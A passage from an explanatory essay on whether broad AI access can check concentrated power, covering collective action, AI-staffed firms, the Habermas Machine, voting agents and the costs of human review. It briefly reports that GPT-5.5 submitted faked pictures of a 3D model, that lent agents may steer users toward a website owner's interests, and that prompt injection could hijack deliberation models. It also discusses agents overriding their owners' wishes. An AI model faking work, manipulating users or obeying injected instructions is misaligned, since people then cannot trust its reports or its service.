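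Winning an election usually requires persuading far more people. Many people can write propaganda, but the owner of a popular social network or AI assistant can influence what millions of people see. If everyone has an equally good AI writer, that owner still has the larger audience. The bigger danger in mass persuasion is therefore probably the second kind, in which only the strongest can attack cheaply, but the evidence is limited.

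Surveillance fits the second kind more clearly. A government can combine AI with cameras, official records and police who act on the results, while a citizen with the same model has none of these. Bostrom saw a strong trend towards states being able to monitor people in the physical world. He calculated that monitoring everyone would cost roughly 1% of world GDP, assuming about $140 per person a year.

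Encryption offers some protection, and Bostrom was less sure how the balance would develop online. But cameras that can see people's screens and keyboards could make encryption much less useful. Giving everyone a private AI assistant would not solve this problem if the state could watch people use it.

### Military force

Cheap drones could let weaker groups attack expensive targets. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a scenario in which millions of drones attack an aircraft carrier and its escorts. Larger swarms would probably help attackers at first, but defenders might later regain the advantage by filling the air around the target with their own drones, though Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

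Conquering a country takes large forces and the factories to supply them, which AI tools cannot provide by themselves. Wide access could therefore help small groups cause disruption, such as by destroying a ship, while only the strongest states could conquer a country. This conclusion rests on models and historical examples, and AI may affect some weapons differently from others.

Even a shift towards defence might not make states safer straight away. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they need few weapons to deter attacks. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence takes many weapons and the wars that still happen are large. When attackers have a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less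 destructive.

A short war may still be the worst result for people who fear domination, because it could let one state conquer another before anyone else can help. Bostrom adds that a technology can make war more likely by favouring whoever strikes first, even if every state would prefer peace. Giving both sides the same weapon would not remove that danger, since each would still have a reason to use it first.

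## Can many separate people match one organisation staffed by AI?

Even with equal tools and strong defences, a large population may be weaker than its combined abilities suggest. An organisation can put most of its resources behind one plan, while separate people have to agree on a plan and then each decide whether to help.

In the earlier contest between one actor with 10 units of resources and 90 people with 1 unit each, the people almost always won if they pooled everything. If each contributed only 5%, they would have 4.5 units against the actor's 10. At a decisiveness of 2, the actor would win 83% of the time.

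### Why people leave shared tasks to others

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a large group of rational, self-interested people usually will not act on a common interest, even if they all agree on what they want and how to get it.

Suppose a factory plans to increase its emissions, which would cost each of 10,000 residents $300, or $3 million in total. A legal campaign costing $1 million would certainly stop it, and a smaller one would have a proportionally smaller chance. A resident who gives $100 raises the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. That is worth $300 to the residents together, but only 3 cents to the person who pays. The factory's owner may have just $2 million at stake, but gets the full benefit of whatever it spends on lawyers.

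Olson gave three reasons why larger groups find it harder to act:

- Each member receives a smaller share of the benefit.
- It is less likely that one member, or a few, will gain enough to pay for the whole effort.
- Finding the members, bargaining with them and running an organisation cost more in total.

Cheaper organisation would remove only the last obstacle. A resident would still be paying $100 to gain 3 cents.

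The residents would be in a much better position if one of them owned a hotel that would lose $1.5 million. The owner would have reason to fund the campaign alone, and everyone else would benefit for free. Olson thought a large group without such a member needs "selective incentives", rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person contributes. He concluded, for example, that most trade unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership.

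Olson accepted that altruistic people might act together without such incentives, but he thought this rarely mattered in practice. That seems too pessimistic. The political economist Elinor Ostrom documented many communities that successfully manage shared fisheries and forests through their own rules, though these communities are far smaller than a country.

### Why firms use orders instead of bargaining

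Organisations avoid much of this difficulty by paying people to follow instructions. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that firms exist, even though prices can coordinate production, because using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts. A builder who hires a carpenter for a year does not have to agree a new price for every door.

Managers also need fewer relationships when they coordinate through a headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) note in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that n managers who all deal directly with one another need n(n − 1) links, counting each direction separately, while a headquarters needs only n. For 100 managers, that is 9,900 links compared with 100. A headquarters can also enforce agreements more easily, because it can cut a manager off from the whole network.

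### What an organisation gains from AI workers

However, orders can lose their meaning as they pass down through an organisation. If each level of management passes on 90% of what the leader intended, only 59% remains after five levels. Employees may also have aims of their own.

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) imagines a company in which AIs do all the work, including management. Patel thinks people underestimate such companies because they picture everyone having a very smart assistant and overlook what AIs, as software, can do together.

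A company staffed by AI could make as many copies of its best engineer, or of a whole team that works well together, as its computers can run. In Patel's main example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. They plan every product and handle every negotiation according to a single strategy. A central AI absorbs what the copies learn and creates new copies that already know it, whereas human employees may need years of training.

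AI workers that shared the leader's goals would have no reason to strike or leak documents. But developers cannot yet guarantee that AIs will have the goals they intend. The AI workers' parameters could also leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did, and anyone with enough computers could then run the same workforce. Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

Buterin applied similar reasoning to governments in *My techno-optimism*. OpenAI was serving more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he feared that the same kinds of management tools would let 500 people, or even a board of five, rule a country. He quoted the Chinese proverb "the sky is high, the emperor is far away" to illustrate that people kept some practical freedom even under despots, who had to delegate to local officials and could not pay attention to everyone. AI could remove those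 limits by collecting and interpreting information about the whole population.

The comparison with OpenAI has weaknesses. OpenAI's customers wanted its service, while people may resist a ruler. OpenAI also relied on many people outside the company, including those who built and ran its computers. A small elite would likewise need police and soldiers, or machines to replace them.

### Shared errors and uninformed leaders

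Workers that are copies of one another make the same mistakes. If 101 advisers each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if they are copies that always give the same answer. A population that uses many different models and its own experience may therefore avoid some mistakes that an AI-staffed organisation would make everywhere at once. It loses this advantage if most people take advice from the same few models.

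Large organisations also tend to leave their leaders poorly informed. Patel points out that a chief executive today sees mainly filtered reports and dashboards. An AI chief executive could take in far more, but the shareholders would know as little as they do now, so they would find it even harder to check whether the AI was serving them. A human ruler would have the same difficulty checking AI officials.

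Patel also expects planning inside a huge firm to drift from reality unless profits and losses keep correcting it. A ruler without rivals would lack that correction, but could stay in power for a long time while governing badly.

### Moving local knowledge to the centre

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could know enough to run an economy well. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty, so the people on the spot should make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this case because it puts local knowledge into digital form, which owners can copy (as Brynjolfsson described in *The Turing Trap*), and lets headquarters process much more of that knowledge.

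In one model, a business has a headquarters and several local managers, as a café chain does. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. Managers who own their cafés have more reason to make the effort, because they can still profit if talks with headquarters break down. As long as the knowledge stays in the managers' heads, the business as a whole does better if they own the cafés.

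Once AI can record the knowledge, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the cafés. In the model, this is certain to be more efficient if:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of managers and K is the number of cafés whose information headquarters can process. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the productivity of effort by λ, and α is the fraction of the effort's value that a manager could get without headquarters.

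With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can process information about only 10 of them would have to make effort about 12 times as productive to meet this condition. If AI lets it process information about all 100, it only has to make effort 1.2 times as productive. Central ownership can be better even when the condition isn't met.

In the model, managers can form only coalitions that include headquarters. This assumption leaves out the possibility that AI could help separate people coordinate without a centre.

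Retailers were centralising decisions long before today's AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and even when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers decided what each shop would stock. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017.

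Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider such trends consistent with their theory, and cite research showing that firms investing heavily in information technology grow larger. But many other things changed retail during those decades, and most of this evidence predates powerful AI.

They expect some decisions to remain local because headquarters reacts too slowly, AI handles rare situations badly, or the law requires a person to decide. The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the Khaleej Times in 2023 that even a very powerful language model might not capture the knowledge Hayek was writing about, which "by its nature cannot enter into statistics".

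### Moving central knowledge outwards

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that AI could also give people outside headquarters the knowledge held there. In a franchise, much of the knowledge about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, while a manual already covers many local decisions. With advanced AI, an independent restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain.

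Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. This suggests AI can replace some of what people gain from colleagues. But if everyone has AI, the individuals will be competing with organisations that have it too.

Goldfarb also points to Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which give millions of small sellers sophisticated tools for payments and logistics but leave business decisions to them. The sellers still depend on the platform's owner, much as people with API access depend on an AI company. Goldfarb accepts that decentralisation requires AI to spread widely, and thinks competition between several models would limit their developers' power.

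### Personal agents that bargain

If AI made it easy to find allies, strike bargains and enforce agreements, people acting together could do some of what now takes a large organisation. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisages agents that "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify" on behalf of the people they represent.

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the most detailed account of how this might work. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In one example, a factory proposes to increase its emissions. The personal agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition in a nanosecond and name the price at which the residents would accept the pollution.

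One resident might demand an absurd sum and hold up the deal. Krier suggests a bargaining club in which each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software combines these minimums into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price. Krier argues that exaggerating then only risks losing the deal. But if the deal needs everyone's consent, the member with the highest minimum sets the price for everyone and may still gain by exaggerating. Krier also proposes a fee that rises with the price a person claims.

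The club gives people a good reason to join if only members are paid. Stopping the pollution altogether is harder, because residents who contribute nothing get clean air too. Agents could collect pledges that become payable only if enough people sign, such as 8,000 pledges of $125 for the $1 million campaign. Olson's objection to a similar idea applies here, because each resident would rather be among the 2,000 who pay nothing. If all 10,000 had to sign, any one of them could hold out for a bribe. Resisting a would-be ruler raises the same problem, since people who take no risks also keep their freedom if others succeed.

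Agreements also need someone to enforce them. Krier relies on the state to do this, but accepts that a ruler can break a promise because nobody can enforce it against them. Public records and automated audits might make cheating more embarrassing, but they would not stop a ruler who did not care. Easier bargaining therefore protects people better against a company that has to obey the courts than against a government that controls the courts.

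The agents may not be loyal to their users either. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring to a website from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the website lends them. A borrowed agent is convenient, but it may steer its user towards what suits the website's owner, and a website might refuse to deal with agents that people bring themselves. Krier expects users to abandon disloyal agents, but they face the same obstacles as people switching AI providers.

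Shahidi and colleagues also warn that one person could use AI to create many false identities. A factory owner could fill the residents' coalition with invented neighbours who vote to accept a low price. Identity checks could prevent this. One existing system scans people's irises to confirm that each member is a different human, but such systems would need very many people to join to be useful on a large scale.

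### What groups of AI agents have done so far

Experiments have not yet shown that large groups of AI agents coordinate well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found that groups of agents often failed to beat a good single agent and sometimes gave less accurate answers. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that one search agent outperformed several working together.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat these results as a reason to expect centralisation, because an organisation may need only one strong agent. But the results also cast doubt on whether Patel's company would work, since it depends on huge numbers of AIs working together with almost no misunderstanding. Both studies are from 2025, and newer models may cooperate better.

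Project Deal came closer to what Krier describes, because its agents bargained on behalf of different people. But each deal was between a buyer and a seller who both expected to gain. None of these studies tested whether thousands of agents could hold a coalition together while a richer opponent tried to split it.

### Who gains more from cheaper coordination?

People who cannot organise at all have the most to gain from AI agents that make organising cheaper. If a factory would cause each resident a loss of $300, but organising the residents to prevent it costs $400 each, a campaign is not worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile if agents reduce that cost to $4. The factory's managers could already work together, so a similar saving hardly affects whether they act.

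But AI lowers costs inside organisations too. *Cores and Seams*, a blog essay, points out that AI can serve as a purchasing department for someone who works alone and as an endless supply of middle managers for a large firm. Whether organisations grow or shrink depends on whether the costs of working within them fall faster than the costs of dealing with outsiders, and nobody yet knows which will.

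Easier bargaining also makes it easier to break up a coalition. If 8,000 of the 10,000 residents must pledge, the factory only has to win over 2,001. Its agents could privately offer each resident $50 not to sign, and many might accept because one pledge hardly affects the result. The factory would spend about $100,000 to protect $2 million. The coalition could fine members who leave, but it would need to sign them up before the factory reached them.

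A coalition is also slow if its members keep the final say. The factory's AIs could change their offer every few seconds, while 8,000 residents might need days to consider each one. Krier's coalition can form in a nanosecond only because the agents act without asking anyone, which makes them autonomous AI. People could set limits in advance, such as the lowest price they would accept. But a group that wants to resist a powerful actor has to decide on more than a price, and its members may disagree about what they want instead.

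## Can AI-assisted deliberation help people act together?

AI may be able to help a large group work out what it wants by letting far more people deliberate together than a meeting could hold. Deliberating means discussing an issue and weighing the reasons on each side before deciding. Supporters hope that millions of people could find common ground this way and then direct the governments, courts and regulators that restrain the powerful.

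### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known experiment used a system that Google DeepMind named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how the Habermas Machine handles a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

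1. About five people each write a short opinion in private.
2. A language model writes many candidate "group statements" that try to express what the members have in common.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as if it were counting votes, to choose which statements to show the group.
5. The members rank those statements themselves and privately write critiques of the winner.
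6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the members rank these too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The counting method can find a compromise that few members rank first. Suppose five members are choosing between lowering the voting age now, trying it first in local elections, and keeping it at 18. Two members prefer lowering it now, then the trial, then 18. Two others have the opposite order. The fifth prefers the trial, then lowering it now. Only one member ranks the trial first, but it wins because it beats each alternative by three votes to two.

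### What the experiments found

In all, 5,734 adults in the UK took part. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to act as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing statements that their group liked. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

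The machine had a modest advantage over human mediators who were not professionals. Its statements were about 20 words longer than theirs, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The difference in speed was larger, as the machine took seconds and the humans took several minutes.

The researchers also measured agreement within groups, as the percentage of members on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, for example from a 60–40 split to 64–36, but did not change among people who only read one another's opinions. Human mediators whose statements beat the machine's seemed to bring groups together about as well as the machine did, so the method of mediation may matter more than the AI.

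The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

Tessler and colleagues then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who were representative of the UK population. The participants discussed nine questions in three weekly sessions of an hour each. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five:

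| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the first two. Opinions on Brexit did not move at all.

A real citizens' assembly would also have heard from experts. The Habermas Machine does not inform participants or check their facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that doing so would take separate systems. The experiment also could not change prison or asylum policy, so nobody had much reason to cheat.

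### Is agreement the right goal?

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the objections several critics raised in 2025. Volpe argued that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that maximises agreement may work against the free reasoning he valued. Palomo Hernández pointed out that choosing what to maximise is itself political.

Whoever picks the rule for selecting a group's statement decides how much protection a minority gets. For example, five people might rate two statements from 1 to 7, giving the first four 7s and a 1, and the second four 5s and a 4. The first has the higher average, but the second is better for the least satisfied person. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine tried selecting statements both ways.

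People who want to resist a powerful actor need enough agreement to settle on a plan. But a statement can win wide support by being vague. For example, a factory and its neighbours might all endorse "responsible management" of pollution.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept that large groups may produce short, bland statements. They also warn that it is hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes views that nobody expressed. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

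No one has tested this on a real population yet, and it could lose minority views. If 10% of the residents held a view and were spread evenly, each table would have one of them. If every table's statement left out that view, it would not reach the next level, even though 100 people held it.

### What governments have tried

Governments have more experience with Polis, an online platform that can map opinion without text written by a language model. People post short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights the statements that different groups support. Because it works from votes, it can miss people's reasons for them.

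In 2015 the Taiwanese forum vTaiwan used Polis to consult people on how to regulate Uber, and the government later adopted rules that reflected points participants agreed on, such as requiring insurance. This is probably the best-known case in which an opinion map influenced the law. However, officials had invited the consultation and still decided what to enact.

California modelled its programme, Engaged California, on Taiwan's. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026) describes two pilots. In one, thousands of people affected by the Los Angeles fires helped produce 19 recommendations, and in the other, more than 1,450 state employees offered over 2,500 ideas for making government more efficient.

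In May 2026 the state invited every resident to say how AI was affecting their work and what the government should do about it. A smaller group, chosen to reflect the workforce, was then to discuss the ideas in live forums. The state used AI to help turn the responses into policy recommendations, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*.

Engaged California's *What we heard* reports over 2,700 participants, fewer than one in 10,000 Californians. Participants most strongly supported making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for the safe use of AI. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that the recommendations will "help guide" policy.

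Small assemblies can go into more depth. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They put in more than 1,000 hours in total and approved 35 recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. That is an average of at least 25 hours each, compared with three hours in DeepMind's virtual assembly.

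Elsewhere, governments mostly use AI to read and answer what citizens send them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) reports that analysing comments, answering questions and translating were especially common uses in a study of 50 projects in 22 countries. These uses make it easier for governments to listen to citizens, but do not oblige governments to act on what they hear.

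### AI agents that vote for their owners

Even people who care about an issue rarely have time to follow every decision about it. In February 2026 Buterin proposed that personal AI agents vote on their owners' behalf in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). These are online groups whose members vote on shared funds and software, and members who hold more of the group's digital tokens usually get more votes. A few large holders often determine the results (Fortune, 2026).

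Rodrigues (2026), in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*, describes Buterin's plan for using personal AI agents in DAO governance. Each agent would learn its owner's values from past messages and stated views, vote on routine matters and flag important ones. It would ask its owner when it was unsure what they would want. Zero-knowledge proofs would keep each vote secret and anonymous, which would make votes harder to buy. Agents would also bet on which proposals were likely to pass, to help filter out spam.

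Higher turnout could weaken a dominant voter. If one holder has 30% of the tokens and only a tenth of everyone else's tokens vote, that holder casts 81% of the votes. If AI agents voted on everyone's behalf, the holder's share would fall to 30%. But even at full turnout, the other holders could not outvote someone with 51% of the tokens.

One objection is that the agent may misjudge what its owner wants. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, which promotes a rival system, criticizes Buterin's plan for having a machine interpret people's values when they could express them directly. The rival system would have people make seven decisions a day themselves, which could take up to two hours, so it does little for those who lack the time.

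It is also unclear what a faithful agent should do when its owner's wishes seem unwise. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes an agent that votes as its owner would from one that votes for what it thinks is in the owner's long-term interests. If agents of the second kind represented a whole population, they could vote for something most people opposed.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to Buterin's idea on a public website. Each AI agent interviews its owner, remembers the answers and joins deliberations while the owner is away. Owners can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. By the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions.

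Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing their owners about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents that had more information about their owners did not write more distinctive opinions, and neither did agents hosted elsewhere, which probably ran on a wider range of models. This evidence is early, because only 33 of the opinions compared came from interviews on the topic, but it suggests that the agents' opinions came partly from the models rather than the owners.

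AI agents that vote for their owners could decide a close vote if they fall back on the model's usual answer when they know too little about their owners. If 300 of 1,000 agents did this and the other 700 split evenly, the model's answer would win by 650 to 350. Having agents ask their owners when unsure would help only if the agents could tell that they knew too little. Habermolt's agents were supposed to join only the deliberations they knew enough about, but their opinions still converged.

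### Who sets the question and runs the model?

Whoever chooses the question can keep the most important options off the agenda. A government could ask how AI companies should report accidents without asking whether the companies should be so large. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about generative AI. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) found that the teams shared many unspoken assumptions, and suggested that better forms of participation might come from outside the technology industry.

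The model's owner can also influence the result by controlling which statements the model writes. In the voting-age example, lowering the age immediately would have won by three votes to two if the machine had not written the compromise. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had caused the changes of opinion in their assembly. But they were looking for accidental bias in their own system, and a company or government that wanted a particular result could bias such a system deliberately.

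Summaries present the same problem. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that a summary determines "what becomes visible, what disappears", and that people should be able to trace it back to the original comments and challenge it. But a ruler who could read those comments could use them to identify opponents.

### Who is missing, and who is fake?

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A consultation about AI that used AI could therefore miss many of AI's strongest critics. The Habermas Machine may also work less well for some participants, because language models can be worse at predicting the preferences of people who do not write in standard English.

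Fake participants could change the result of an open consultation. Suppose 2,700 people respond to one about a new data centre, with 1,620 (60%) against and 1,080 in favour. The developer would need only 541 invented supporters to reverse the result, and AI could give each one a different story and writing style. The Habermas Machine's voting rule prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, but it does not stop someone from voting many times through invented participants.

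Random selection is a good defence against fake participants, because the organisers decide whom to invite and can check that they are real. Nobody could have flooded the Snohomish assembly with fake residents. But random selection also limits how many people can take part, and AI was supposed to remove that limit. Buterin's zero-knowledge proofs would allow a larger vote only if someone had first verified that each voter was real and eligible.

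Real participants can cheat as well. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that the Habermas Machine assumes people are sincere, and that some might learn to manipulate it. In their experiments, critiquing a statement increased the minority's influence, so a person might gain by pretending to dislike it.

A participant could also attack the model directly. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI in text that it is supposed to treat as information. For example, an opinion about a park might include an instruction to ignore everyone else's opinions. Buterin himself has warned that if AI allocates money, people will put such instructions "in as many places as they can", according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*.

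### Must anyone obey the result?

Usually nobody has to act on what a deliberation recommends. Matt Leighninger of the National Civic League, an American organisation that promotes public participation, looked back over more than three decades of deliberative projects in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (2026). Leighninger concluded that technically excellent projects often produce thoughtful recommendations that "quietly go nowhere", while more modest ones sometimes change policy. If so, better AI tools for reaching agreement would not fix the most common failure.

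In *California wants to hear from you*, the California Office of Data and Innovation told residents that their answers about AI would "help shape what the state does next". This wording does not commit the state to adopting those answers. A state bill, AB 2103, would require reports on each deliberation's recommendations and on what happened to the previous year's recommendations. The state Assembly passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to FastDemocracy's *Office of Data and Innovation* (2026). Such reports would make it more embarrassing for officials to ignore residents, but officials could still do so.

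Deliberation can change important rules when an institution is willing to act on it. In the United States, patients, doctors and others debated how to allocate donated kidneys, which led to a new formula that weighs ten factors. Tessler and colleagues use this example in their 2026 paper because the process worked but took 20 years. AI might have made it much faster, but only because the body that allocated kidneys already existed and was willing to change its method.

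Agreement alone can give people some power where elections are free. A politician who learns that 80% of voters support the same limit on AI companies has a reason to adopt it, and a rival has a reason to promise it. Deliberation could also produce the agreed list of reforms that Kokotajlo thought the public lacked when judging OpenAI. People would then know what to demand, though each might still leave the effort to others.

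These benefits depend on voters being able to remove politicians and on courts being able to enforce the laws those politicians pass. AI-assisted deliberation is therefore better at helping people decide how to use existing checks on power than at creating new ones. If one actor controls the courts and the army, a million people could agree fully on a demand and have no way to enforce it.

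## What happens if one actor replaces its people with autonomous AI?

Courts can enforce a public decision only because judges, clerks and police officers carry it out. The argument that wide access to AI prevents the concentration of power assumes that every powerful organisation will keep needing people in this way. But a single company, army or government could let AI make decisions that its rivals still leave to people. It might then act faster than those rivals, and it would no longer depend on people who could refuse to help.

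### What human review costs

Suppose a task takes a team 100 hours, including 10 hours to review the work. If AI does the other 90 hours of work 100 times as fast, in 0.9 hours, and people still do the review, the task takes 10.9 hours, which is about 9 times as fast as before. If AI also does the review at the same speed, the task takes one hour, which is 100 times as fast as before.

In general, if review takes a fraction h of the original time and AI does the rest s times faster, the team speeds up by this factor:

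1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share of the original time that people spend on review | AI is 100 times faster | AI is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 50 times | 91 times |
| None | 100 times | 1,000 times |

With 10% review, the team can become at most 10 times as fast, however good the AI gets. Better AI therefore widens the defector's lead even when everyone has the same model. If speed counted as resources in the ratio form, the defector would have a 92% chance of beating an otherwise equal rival at a decisiveness of just 1.

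The example leaves out mistakes, which review is meant to catch. Suppose 5% of tasks go wrong without review, and human reviewers catch every error. While the reviewed team completes 9 tasks, the defector completes 100, 95 good and 5 bad. If each bad task cancels out 17 good ones, the defector is left with a net 10 good tasks, hardly more than its rival. If each cancels out 20, the defector would have been better off doing nothing.

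A company that writes advertisements might therefore gain by dropping human review, while one that designs bridges probably would not. But the risk of mistakes deters a company only if it suffers the harm itself. If a factory's AI lets chemicals into a river, most of the harm may fall on people downstream.

The reviewed team could also hire ten times as many reviewers and run many tasks at once. That would cost more but recover much of the lost output. It would not help when a single decision has to be made quickly, as in a cyberattack.

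### Do people still improve the results?

An actor loses little by removing people who no longer improve its work. The longest test of whether people still help has been in chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine had mattered more than the players' strength. But in a similar tournament in 2017, a chess program playing alone came first, and the best team of human and program came third. Today a person who overrules a strong chess program is usually making a mistake.

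Human help in chess therefore stayed valuable for a decade or two after machines overtook the best player. Other work may not follow the same course. Chess has fixed rules, a clear winner and millions of games for programs to practise on, but a mayor deciding whether to close a hospital has nothing similar to learn from.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when they were worse, probably because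 people who know a subject well can tell when to trust the AI.

If that pattern holds, people will add less as AI improves. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most tested decisions with a known right answer. They also measured average performance. An officer who sometimes overrules a good missile-warning system might lower average accuracy and still be worth keeping in case the system makes a rare, serious error.

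More recent tests measure how much paid work AI can do without human help. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, such as animations, building designs and data analyses. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

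In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3% in November 2026.

Better models account for only part of the rise. In the July test, a second AI checked each piece of work and sent it back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. A defector could use the same setup, so the scores are still a fair guide to what it might achieve. They are less informative about other kinds of work, because the index excludes projects that require physical labour or conversations with a client.

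Nearly 60% of the projects still failed in November, and a company without human reviewers might not know which ones. The index's organisers tried replacing their human evaluators with AI, and 新智元 reports that the AI evaluators overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which someone could have discovered only by opening the model itself.

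People seem to add most where the work requires judgement. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests for its researchers to use. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

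Teams that keep their people also get faster as models improve. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a program for training AI run faster. Those who used Fable 5 made as much progress in about 4.4 hours as those who used an older model, Opus 4.6, made in eight.

In late 2026, an organisation that replaced all its people with AI would probably do worse at anything that needs good judgement. An organisation could already gain by removing people only from work that a computer can check, and rising scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest that the range of such work is growing quickly.

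### Why rivals may follow

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that developers will find it hard to stop at AI that only advises. A tool AI answers questions and leaves the action to a person, while an agent AI acts by itself. Agents save the time and wages of the person who would otherwise act on the advice. Branwen argued that they can also become more intelligent, because they choose what to examine and learn from the results. A program that diagnoses engine faults from a fixed list of readings will miss some that it could have found by ordering one more measurement. Even a developer who only wants better advice therefore has a reason to let the AI take some actions. Coding assistants, for example, began by suggesting the next line and now write and test whole programs.

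Competition can then spread the change. Suppose three insurers have staff approve every claim, and one lets AI decide instead, cuts its prices by 8% and starts taking the others' customers. The other two must follow or lose business, even if the managers of all three think human approval is better for customers.

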